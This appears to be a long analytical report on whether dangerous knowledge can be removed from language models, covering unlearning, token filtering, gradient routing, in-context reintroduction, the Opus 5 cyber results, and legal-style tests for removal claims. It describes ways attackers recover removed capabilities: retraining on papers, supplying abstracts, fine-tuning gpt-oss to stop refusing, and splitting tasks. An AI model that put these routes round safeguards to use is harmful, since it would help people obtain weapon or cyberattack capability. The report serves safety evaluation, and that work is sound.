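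The obvious response is to remove the supporting facts too. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to remove as few of them as possible. They search for chains of facts that connect the two ends of the forgotten fact, discard chains that don't support it, and look for the smallest set of facts whose removal breaks every remaining chain, known as a *minimum cut*.

Their example comes from the Harry Potter books. Suppose a model must forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are brother and sister. It also knows the following, with invented figures for its confidence:

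1. Arthur is Ron's father (0.95).
2. Arthur is Ginny's father (0.80).
3. Molly is Ron's mother (0.90).
4. Molly is Ginny's mother (0.70).

If the model forgets only the target fact, two routes back to it remain, one through each parent. Forgetting that Arthur is Ginny's father closes only one of them, so the developer has to remove at least one fact from each route. Wang and colleagues treat the model's confidence in a fact as the penalty for removing it, so here they would remove facts 2 and 4, for a total penalty of 1.50, compared with 3.35 for removing all four. Even removing only those two leaves the model unable to identify Ginny's parents.

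Ron and Ginny also have five brothers. If the model stores how each brother is related to both of them, there are five more routes, for a total of seven. No two of these routes share a fact, so the developer must remove at least seven facts. Removing every fact that links Ginny to a parent or brother would be enough, but it would delete all her immediate family relationships to hide one.

Wang and colleagues tested the approach on the 100 facts from the books that had the most supporting chains. The results below are for Gemma 4 31B, using NPO with a term that protects retained material. A score of 1 in the first column means every supporting chain they checked was broken.

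| What the model had to forget | Supporting chains broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target facts only | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| The targets and a minimum cut | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Removing every supporting fact destroyed most of what the model knew about related topics. When this was done with plain gradient ascent, all of that knowledge was lost, and the model's score on the reasoning test fell from 0.81 before unlearning to zero. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but left many chains intact, partly because the search had not found them all. On a second model, Qwen3.5-27B, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200. A field such as virology contains far more than 200 facts, so it would probably be even harder to stop a model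 from rebuilding it.

### When an attacker can check the answer

The harm from derivation also depends on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of correctly deriving a missing step, and someone asks it five times. If the attempts are independent and the person can check each answer, they fail only when all five are wrong:

1 − 0.4⁵ = 1 − 0.01024 ≈ 0.99

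If they can't check the five answers, they have no way to tell which is right. Picking one leaves their chance of success at 0.6. Choosing the most common answer would raise it slightly, to about 0.68, even if all the wrong answers were the same.

The difference grows with the number of missing steps. With five missing steps and one attempt at each, the chance of getting them all right is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Someone who can check every step and try each one up to five times succeeds about 95 percent of the time. Someone who can check only the finished result has about a 33 percent chance of succeeding in five complete attempts.

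Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, because a model that lacks a necessary fact may make the same mistake every time. If it always derives the same 60 percent of steps and never derives the rest, further attempts add nothing, whether or not the person can check them. Evaluators therefore need to record how success changes with repeated attempts, because the average over single attempts can be the same whether the mistakes vary or repeat.

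Answers are much easier to check in some fields than in others. A programmer who suspects a buffer overflow can run the program and often see within seconds whether it crashes. A mistake in a biology experiment may take weeks to show up, and the experimenter may not know which step caused it. So if a model correctly derived the missing knowledge equally often in both fields, that would cast more doubt on a removal claim about cyberattacks than on one about biological weapons.

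### Damage to knowledge that nobody asked to remove

Unlearning can also remove too much. In tests by Li and colleagues, scores on general biology and computer science held up well, but scores on the introductory virology and computer security parts of MMLU fell sharply. A nurse or a network administrator needs much of this knowledge. Li and colleagues had collected texts on biology and computing to protect it, but their method worked better when the retain set covered other subjects, because training on text close to the forgotten subject tended to restore what had been removed. They left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss.

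The damage can spread well beyond neighbouring subjects. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, RMU lowered Llama's general knowledge score by almost 20 points, although the early version of the method had lowered Zephyr-7B's by only 1.5. Atil and colleagues developed a variant of RMU that gave the best balance between forgetting and general knowledge on three of four models. On the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, it scored zero, which on their scale suggests that the model was only guessing on general knowledge questions.

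A lender that drops zip codes can retrain its model and measure how much accuracy it has lost, but a developer that removes a dangerous capability may not know which questions would show what else its model has lost. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that making a model forget one person, brand or other entity can damage its knowledge of others that seem unrelated but share internal representations with the first. They also found that checking only whether the requested removal worked won't reveal this damage.

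## What happens when the dangerous material is never taught?

Training dangerous knowledge into a model that never saw it is much harder than restoring it in a model that unlearned it. Small models trained on filtered text have stayed ignorant of the filtered material through thousands of steps of further training, with little loss of ability in other subjects. But a filtered model can still use a dangerous document it is given, and a strong model may work out some of what the filter removed. Withholding practice at a skill seems to achieve less than withholding facts. Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, and the model still became very good at them.

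### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that were bad at medicine but good at biology. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject because models cheap enough to train repeatedly have no dangerous capabilities.

Most earlier filters kept or dropped whole documents. Rathi and Radford filtered *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes one at a time. A news report about a war may include two sentences on a disease spreading among refugees, and a document filter has to either keep those sentences or drop the whole report. Models can also learn a surprising amount from short passages. The early language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

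To find the medical tokens, they worked in four steps:

1. They took a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. One language model described each feature in words and another picked out the medical ones, which left about 600.
2. They ran a sample of documents through the tool and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of those features.
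3. They extended each label to neighbouring tokens that activated even one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", this can catch the whole phrase as well as the last word.
4. Labelling the entire training corpus this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small, cheap classifier to imitate the labels. It reads text in both directions, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the words around it.

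They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced those tokens, so the model never saw them.

The second version worked better. In the largest model, it caused a 7,000-fold *compute slowdown* in medicine, meaning an unfiltered model could have learned to predict medical text equally well with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents caused only about a 30-fold slowdown. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. They also answered patients' questions in their own words. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and a separate model graded the filtered models' answers correct no more than about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

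Knowledge of biology suffered slightly, and the other sciences and the humanities showed no loss. The damage depends on how strict the filter is. Rathi and Radford tried settings that removed 3 to 50 percent of all tokens, and for the same loss of medical knowledge, the token filter always damaged biology less than the document filter. Filtering compares well with the unlearning methods that damaged knowledge of introductory virology along with dangerous virology.

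Filtering would also make more work for an attacker who has the weights. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took about 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's representations. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much as after RMU.

### Why filtering worked better at scale

Larger models learn more from less, so one might expect filtering to fail as models grow. Rathi and Radford found the opposite, because filtering reduced how much a model gained in medicine from each increase in computing power. In simplified form, suppose an unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, where C is the computing power used in training, and a filtered model's falls in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, with b smaller than a. Leaving out constants, a filtered model trained with C does as well as an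 unfiltered one trained with C^(b/a). The slowdown is therefore

C / C^(b/a) = C^(1 − b/a)

which grows with C. If b were half of a, a hundred times as much computing power would make the slowdown ten times as large.

The slowdown only compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, though, and a safety case depends on what the filtered model can do. As long as b is above zero, a filtered model still learns more medicine as it grows. Suppose a developer trained a filtered model with a million times the computing power used for the largest model in these tests, and the slowdown stayed at 7,000. The filtered model would then know as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 140 times the computing power of that largest one. It would know less if the slowdown kept growing, but nobody has tested this anywhere near that scale.

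Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses. A filter that misses one relevant passage in a hundred leaves ten times as many in a corpus ten times as large. Their classifier disagreed with the labels about 11 percent of the time, and when they deliberately added more errors, filtering quickly became less effective. Making the filter stricter compensated for a poor classifier, but did more harm to the model's other abilities.

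The developer wants to remove the model's skill at medicine, but the classifier finds text *about* medicine. It may therefore also miss text that improves that skill without mentioning medicine, such as a clear lesson in reading statistical tables. This seems not to have mattered much for medicine at the sizes tested, but it would matter more for a skill that people can learn largely from other subjects.

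Removing medical tokens from a model's training data did not make it harder to train the model to refuse medical questions, at least in these tests. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and refused few others. It only had to detect that a question was unlike its training text. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

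### Filtering out biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* tested document filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights and on biology much closer to weapons. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers. If a document contained at least two, a classifier judged whether it was really about the unwanted subject. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with at least two blocked terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

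The researchers also had to fix the test. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark used in most unlearning research, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Some reported unlearning scores may therefore partly reflect test-taking skill. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at about chance level on it.

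The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the same 24,000 papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a rival method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, but restored nothing in the filtered models. Harmless training tends to bring back knowledge that a model still has, so the lack of recovery is good evidence that the filtered models had none left.

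The conditions favoured the filter, because the blocklist came from the same collection of papers that supplied the attack and was closely related to the test. A developer who has to guess what an attacker will want would probably do less well. The models were also weak. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered one once it passed 50 percent on the original WMDP questions, barely more than it could have scored by always choosing the longest answer.

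Ten thousand steps is not many, either. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the text would be harder to get than the computing time. WMDP and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless. A collection of truly dangerous text would require experts willing to write it.

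Filtering can fail when the target is a tendency instead of a body of facts. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without knowing anything in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Cyberattack skill is a mixed case because it involves many facts, but also a way of reading programs that a model can learn from ordinary code.

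A claim of this kind also needs more disclosure than developers have given. In 2025 several leading companies said they filtered harmful text out of pretraining data, but according to *Deep Ignorance* none explained precisely what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

A developer that filters out dangerous knowledge may still want to provide it to a few trusted users, which requires a second model. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, so the developer could make the second model with fairly little extra compute by teaching a filtered model the missing material later.

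Anthropic's GRAM avoids the need for a second model by storing each sensitive subject in its own group of neurons. The developer can keep the virology group for a vaccine laboratory and delete it for everyone else. Researchers call this training method *gradient routing*.

Gradient routing may also handle missing labels better than filtering does. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole network learns from it. Under gradient routing, the network may already use its virology part to process such papers, so much of what it learns from the unlabelled paper could end up there too. Rathi and Radford say gradient routing has this promise in principle, and they suggest it as a direction for research.

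Another approach is to train a new model to imitate the behavior of one that has unlearned the subject, so the new model needn't inherit whatever is still hidden in the old one's weights. Researchers have tried this on models with up to 500 million weights and attacked the results with up to 500 steps of training, a much easier test than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

Like filtering, all these methods leave the ordinary biology in place, so a strong model might still derive some of what they removed.

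### Handing the material back

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtered models could use dangerous material that someone gave them. Another model wrote 1,000 test questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and each was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and very easy with it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it works well alongside filtering. But no model withstood an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the abstract.

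This result is less alarming than it sounds. If any reader can answer the question from the abstract, an attacker who has the abstract doesn't need the model. The risk is more serious when the attacker can find a paper but can't understand it, because a strong filtered model might explain it using the general biology its developer deliberately kept. The models in this experiment were too weak to show whether that would happen.

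Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that no method of removal can stop a user from reintroducing the removed knowledge. In their example, a model has six basic concepts about animals: ears, eyes, tails, being big, being striped and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer removes every trace of tigers from the model. The model still has all six basic concepts, because it needs them to identify cats and zebras. A user can restore the tiger by defining it in one sentence.

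Let M be the original model, M̂ the model after removal, and x a question about the forbidden subject. Their claim is that for some added context,

M̂(context + x) ≈ M(x)

A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because the best it could produce is a model that never saw a tiger, and a user can still explain tigers to that model. The same argument applies to bombs. A model never trained on the word "bomb" can still derive a recipe for one if it knows enough chemistry and someone describes a substance with the right properties.

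This is an argument, not an experiment, and its strength depends on how much information the user has to supply. A tiger can be described in one sentence. The steps for growing a dangerous virus may take hundreds of details, some of which laboratory workers learn by practice and never write down. The removal has worked for practical purposes if the user must supply nearly all of them, but it has achieved very little if the user can supply a goal and the model derives the rest. Shumailov and colleagues don't estimate how much a user would have to supply for any real weapon, and the amount probably shrinks as models get better at reasoning.

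They conclude that developers also have to filter what users ask and what models answer, and they doubt that this will fully work either. Whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and an attacker can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. A refusal may even help the attacker by confirming which recipe is dangerous.

### Piecing a fact together from hints

Missing pieces can come from the training data as well as from users, because the filter may have left hints behind. *Connecting the Dots* gives the example of a developer who deletes every mention of a hazardous fact but leaves descriptions of standard laboratory procedures that imply it. In the paper's best-known experiment, GPT-3.5 worked out that "City 50337" was Paris, but a weakness of the experiment is that the model already knew about Paris.

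Two of the other experiments avoid that weakness. In one, the researchers trained models on the results of single coin flips. The models could then state whether a coin was biased, although no training example mentioned bias and they could not have learned about these invented coins in pretraining. In the other, each invented variable was either 0 or 1, and each training example revealed only whether the sum of several variables was odd or even, so a model had to combine examples to work out one variable's value. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Llama 3 all did better at this than the researchers' baselines.

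So models can infer a fact that no document states and that they had not already learned. However, the facts were tiny and the evidence was abundant. The researchers used up to 32,000 relevant examples to convey the value of a variable that is either 0 or 1, which is a single bit of information. Hints about a laboratory technique would be far fewer and scattered among billions of unrelated sentences.

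GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when they trained it on all of them. The inference therefore probably happened during training, when models produce no written reasoning. A developer who checks a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous knowledge would not see that inference.

Other studies have mixed results. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports that models struggle to combine facts from their training into new knowledge, but do so easily when the same facts are in the prompt. This may differ from the coin experiment because of the tasks, since a prompt suits a few clearly stated facts and training suits thousands of small observations. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts from earlier training documents to make sense of data they meet later. It suggests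 that this ability may also explain why models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable.

All of these studies used models that are now far behind the best. Current models can also reason at length before they answer, so an attacker can ask one to work through what it knows instead of relying on conclusions it drew silently in training. The most useful evidence so far about what strong models can do without being taught comes from an accidental case.

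### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the training of both Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much cyber skill a model gains from general improvement. Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time, shows how skilled a model could be.

The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. All the models ran without their safeguards.

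| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: trials with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

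In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets about 830 starting points in open-source programs, with no hint of where a flaw might be. It has to make each program crash and then turn the crash into control of the program. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found and has to build an attack that reads and copies a secret file. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs scripts on web pages. CyScenarioBench simulates multi-stage attacks on a company's network.

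The 38.5 percent figure for Opus 4.8 is doubtful. Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Opus 4.8 found flaws in 61.5 percent of OSS-Fuzz targets. The two numbers add up to 100, so one of the cards may have reported the failure rate by mistake. If the June figure is right, Opus 5 gained about 18 percentage points over its predecessor, less than half the 41 points that the July card implies. Either way, Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

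It also got much better at exploiting them. On the Firefox test it closed 55 percent of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it produced 99 full exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.8 and 132 for Mythos 5. If withholding cyber tasks was meant to keep this skill out of the Opus models, it worked for at most one generation.

The UK's AI Security Institute rated Opus 5 even higher, judging it similar to Mythos 5, in findings that Anthropic reproduces in the same card. The institute tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an attacker has to take over in a series of steps. Opus 5 took over one company network in eight of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos 5. On a better-defended network that no model had fully taken over, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, though it got less far on average than Mythos 5. Neither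 model took over a simulated industrial plant. The institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once it is inside them. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the institute tested early versions of both models.

### What the comparison can't settle

Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in more than general ability. Its training text runs to May 2026, and by April Anthropic was using the Firefox flaws, which Mozilla had patched, to test another model. That training text could therefore include public discussion of the flaws. This wouldn't explain Opus 5's results on OSS-Fuzz, where the model has to find flaws in fully patched programs. Anthropic also trained Opus 5 on text from other models, which it hasn't named. If a model with strong security skills wrote some of that text, Opus 5 could have learned from it without practising any cyber tasks.

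Anthropic also doesn't define "cyber tasks", and ordinary bug-fixing exercises may not count. The result therefore shows that a model can become good at finding flaws without exercises labelled as security. Finding out how it would have done without any text about security would require filtering that text out of its training data.

The comparison with Mythos 5 is harder to interpret because Anthropic has disclosed little about how it trained that model. Anthropic's description of the training data and process doesn't mention cyber tasks. *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose. The model's predecessor, Mythos Preview, offers a clue. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and its security skill came from training in coding, reasoning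 and acting autonomously.

If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 the same way, none of the three models had practised cyberattacks. Withheld practice could not then explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and the case that general training alone produces such skill would be much stronger. If Mythos 5 did practise cyberattacks, withholding that practice from Opus 5 may have caused part of the gap.

Other results don't settle which explanation is right. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests, which suggests that its weakness at exploits comes from different training. But Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better at long, independent research projects in biology. Building an exploit is also long, independent work, so the same strength could explain why Mythos 5 is better at both.

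Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that cyber skill may be a by-product of general progress. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes that model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. We would expect a steady rise like this if the skill came from general progress, but also if developers were all training harder on security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes some sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, which would make it less likely that the skill depends on one company's special training. But GPT-5.5 does much worse on ExploitBench, where it captured 34 percent of the available points in Anthropic's tests, compared with 69 percent for Mythos Preview.

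The Opus 5 result also doesn't refute the filtering experiments. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, while Anthropic withheld only practice. Medicine includes many facts that nobody could derive from the rest of biology, such as which drug suits which patient, whereas a flaw in a program is visible in the code to anyone who can follow it. Rathi and Radford's largest model was also tiny by current standards. To find out which of these differences matters most, a developer would have to train two copies of a large model, one with security text and one without, and test both on programs neither had seen. The filter would be hard to design because ordinary code and bug reports contain much of the relevant knowledge.

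Anthropic did not treat the missing practice as a safeguard. It gave Opus 5 classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, but let every user search source code for flaws, because programmers need to fix them. Its later models also rely on access controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, with the Mythos version available only to vetted organisations.

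## Which tests from discrimination law carry over to a removal claim?

The most useful test to borrow judges a rule by its effects, because a reviewer can measure what a model still does without knowing where the skill came from. A reviewer who checks only that the dangerous material was absent from the training data, or that the developer meant well, learns more about the developer's conduct than about the danger. Weighing benefits against less harmful alternatives also carries over, but a safety case needs a limit on harm that applies however large the benefit. The numerical thresholds that lawyers use or have proposed don't carry over yet.

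### Was the material absent?

A decision-maker passes the blindness test if it had no access to the protected attribute. In 2019, HUD proposed making this a complete defence for American landlords and lenders whose models were predictive and avoided close proxies. Xiang, in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, points out that the requirement to be predictive would have excluded almost no models, because HUD set no minimum accuracy. HUD dropped the defence from the final rule in 2020 and said it was premature to deal with algorithms more directly.

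For a removal claim, the counterpart is a check of the training data. An auditor can search the data for particular papers and read a random sample of what the filter kept. A sample gives weak assurance about rare material. If 1 percent of the kept documents were dangerous, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So even if an auditor finds nothing dangerous in 300 documents, as many as 1 percent of the rest could still be dangerous, which is ten million documents in a corpus of a billion.

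How strongly a passed test supports a removal claim depends on what the developer withheld from training. The models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked the filtered facts after long retraining, so the absence of those facts from the training data was good evidence for removal. But Claude Opus 5 became good at cyberattacks without practising them, so a lack of practice did little to show that it lacked the skill.

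One justification for blindness also doesn't carry over to AI. Xiang describes the anti-classification principle, under which treating people differently by a protected trait is itself discriminatory. On that view, a lender that is blind to the trait avoids this kind of discrimination even if its lending gap stays the same. But including a virology paper in a training corpus wrongs nobody, so leaving it out matters only if that makes the model less able to help someone do harm.

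Blindness can also make checking harder. Xiang reports that worries about liability have discouraged firms from measuring bias, and that few have the demographic data to do it. A developer that refused to hold any dangerous material would have a similar problem, because its testers could not grade the model's answers.

### Why did the developer keep the related knowledge?

To apply the intent test from *Feeney* to a removal claim, an investigator would look for evidence that the developer kept related knowledge in order to preserve the dangerous capability. Suppose a company announces that it gives its model no hacking practice, then chooses coding exercises by how much each one raises the model's score on break-in tests. That company would fail the test because its removal claim is a pretence. A company that chose the same exercises because its customers want working software would pass.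 An investigator could tell the two companies apart by finding out which scores the staff looked at when choosing the exercises.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness at writing exploits as deliberate. That is some evidence of a good motive, but it doesn't make the skill Opus 5 does have less dangerous.

The intent test also favours developers who don't measure what their models can do. A company that never measures its model's skill at break-ins can hardly have chosen exercises for the sake of that skill. The new Regulation B gives lenders much the same incentive not to look. A safety regulator could remove this incentive by requiring developers to measure the skill, whatever their motives.

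A test of intent must also specify whose intent matters. Courts examine a lender's motives because the lender makes the decision, but when someone misuses a model, the harmful motive belongs to a user the developer has probably never met.

The British treatment of exact proxies carries over better. Eastleigh's council had harmless motives but lost the swimming pool case because nobody could separate pension age from sex. Some knowledge that developers keep is just as hard to separate from what they say they removed. For example, anyone who fully understands how a program copies a long name into a short space in memory understands the buffer overflow. A developer that keeps knowledge of such copying in a model can't claim to have removed knowledge of the overflow, however good its reasons.

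### What can the model still do?

In a disparate-impact case, the claimant compares how two groups fare under one rule. A safety reviewer compares what people achieve with and without the model, or compares the model with others, after testers have tried hard to get its best performance. Even mild encouragement improves results. When Anthropic told models to keep trying whenever they stopped early on ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome, Opus 5's average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 of the benchmark's 16 stages. An attacker who has the weights can do far more to improve performance than tell the model to keep trying.

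OpenAI tried to anticipate such an attacker before it released gpt-oss, a language model with downloadable weights, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested whether attackers could train the model to reach a fixed limit, "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also compared the model with other open models to see whether the release would significantly advance what such models could do in biology.

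In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model as an attacker might. They assumed a skilled team that could not build such a model from scratch but had a computing budget of at least a million dollars to train it further. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero and left its general ability intact. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, along with laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 exercises from hacking competitions.

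The biology training helped a good deal, partly because the model stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own tests, the trained model beat o3, a closed model the company had rated below High, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It still could not match experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, then one of the leading open models.

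The cyber training barely helped. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, and most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon on a promising approach. No version of it could take over any of five simulated networks without hints, and neither could o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75 percent of them. They thought this many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code offline, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

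OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, and the company released it. The scores are long out of date, but the design is still a good template for an effects test.

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It did not halve them for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. When Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, the models did about equally well on biology. A developer who had cited the halving as evidence of reduced capability would have been wrong. But the models may have differed in other ways, and half the data may be enough to learn from, so the result doesn't show what removing all of it would do.

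Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have underestimated a real attacker. Their training sets were small and their tools were simple. They also did not give the model back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so could have improved it further. An attacker who had such documents would probably try this early on. However, the researchers gave the rival open models none of this extra training, which makes the release look worse than it was, because gpt-oss's lead over them was probably smaller than it appeared.

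A comparison with rivals can't replace a fixed limit. If every new open model is three points more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small increase, and after ten releases the total is 30 points. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a high level of risk without any clear jump.

### Is the retained knowledge worth its risk?

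Developers could nearly always justify the knowledge they keep, as lenders can justify using credit histories, so the search for a less harmful alternative is the more demanding part of this test too.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes that decision-makers drop any proxy they can remove without losing accuracy. In one of his examples, an employer needs to hire 100 people and uses a model to predict how much profit each candidate will bring in. If the model uses candidates' field of study at university, it picks 60 men and 40 women. Without that information, it picks 50 of each. The predicted profit is $20 million either way, so the employer has no business reason to keep field of study in the model.

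A developer could treat its training data the same way, by training small models with and without a group of documents. It could then drop the group if doing so lowers scores on dangerous capabilities and keeps scores on useful ones about the same. It could also compare methods of removal. Rathi and Radford's token filter harmed useful capabilities less than document filtering did, so a developer that still filters whole documents should have to explain why it hasn't switched. Advantages found on small models may not carry over to large ones, so the developer would have to repeat the most important comparisons at a larger scale.

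In lending and employment cases, American law makes the claimant find a less discriminatory alternative. Fagan would keep that burden on claimants, provided they get data to test with, because a defendant who has to search has good reason to stop early. He suggests that each side build a model and the court test both on data neither side has seen. This would not work for a leading AI model, because few outsiders can afford to retrain one. There is also no claimant until someone has been harmed. The developer therefore has to do most of the searching, while outsiders can check its work or try removal methods on models with published weights.

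The legal test is also too lenient for the worst risks. A lender that proves its criterion is necessary may keep it if nobody can find a better one, however large the disparity it causes. Under the same rule, a regulator would have to approve a model that could help start a pandemic because nobody knew how to make it safer. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by setting a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so that benefits can count in a model's favour only if its risk is below that limit. British law similarly does not let most defendants justify direct discrimination.

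### Two ways to put a number on a proxy

Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, an essay from 2026, proposes a limit on how much a model's decisions may reveal about a protected trait. The measure is *mutual information*:

I(R;D) = Σ p(r,d) · log₂[p(r | d) / p(r)]

The sum covers every combination of a race r and a decision d, and p(r,d) is the share of applicants with that combination. p(r) is the race's share of all applicants, and p(r | d) is its share of those who got decision d. If decisions are unrelated to race, those two shares are equal, so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

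Swisher's example is a hiring model that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Half of all applicants are white, but white applicants make up 80 percent of those recommended and 20 percent of those turned down. For Black applicants the two figures are reversed. The mutual information is therefore

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.278 bits

In this example, the decision could carry at most one bit of information about the applicant's race, which would reveal it completely. Swisher suggests a ceiling of perhaps 0.1 bits, or 10 percent of the maximum. To exceed it, an organisation would have to show a compelling interest and prove that no less discriminatory design would work. The test is attractive partly because nobody has to work out which of a hundred inputs is the proxy.

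The suggested ceiling is lenient. A model that recommended 65 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants would score only 0.066 bits. Rare decisions barely affect the score. If an employer picks ten people from the same 1,000 applicants and all ten are white, the score is 0.010 bits, because the other 990 decisions carry almost no information about race.

For a removal claim, a fact the developer removed could take the place of race, and the model's answer to a question about that fact could take the place of the decision. On a question with four equally likely options, a model that always answers correctly conveys two bits, and one that guesses conveys none. A model that is right half the time and spreads its mistakes evenly conveys about 0.21 bits, or 10 percent of the maximum. Llama 3.1 8B answered about half the biology questions correctly after researchers had used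 RMU to make it unlearn the subject and then retrained it on other facts. Under Swisher's ceiling, that would be a borderline case, although much of the knowledge had clearly come back. A model that gave a complete recipe for a weapon in one conversation out of a thousand would score close to zero, like the employer with ten hires.

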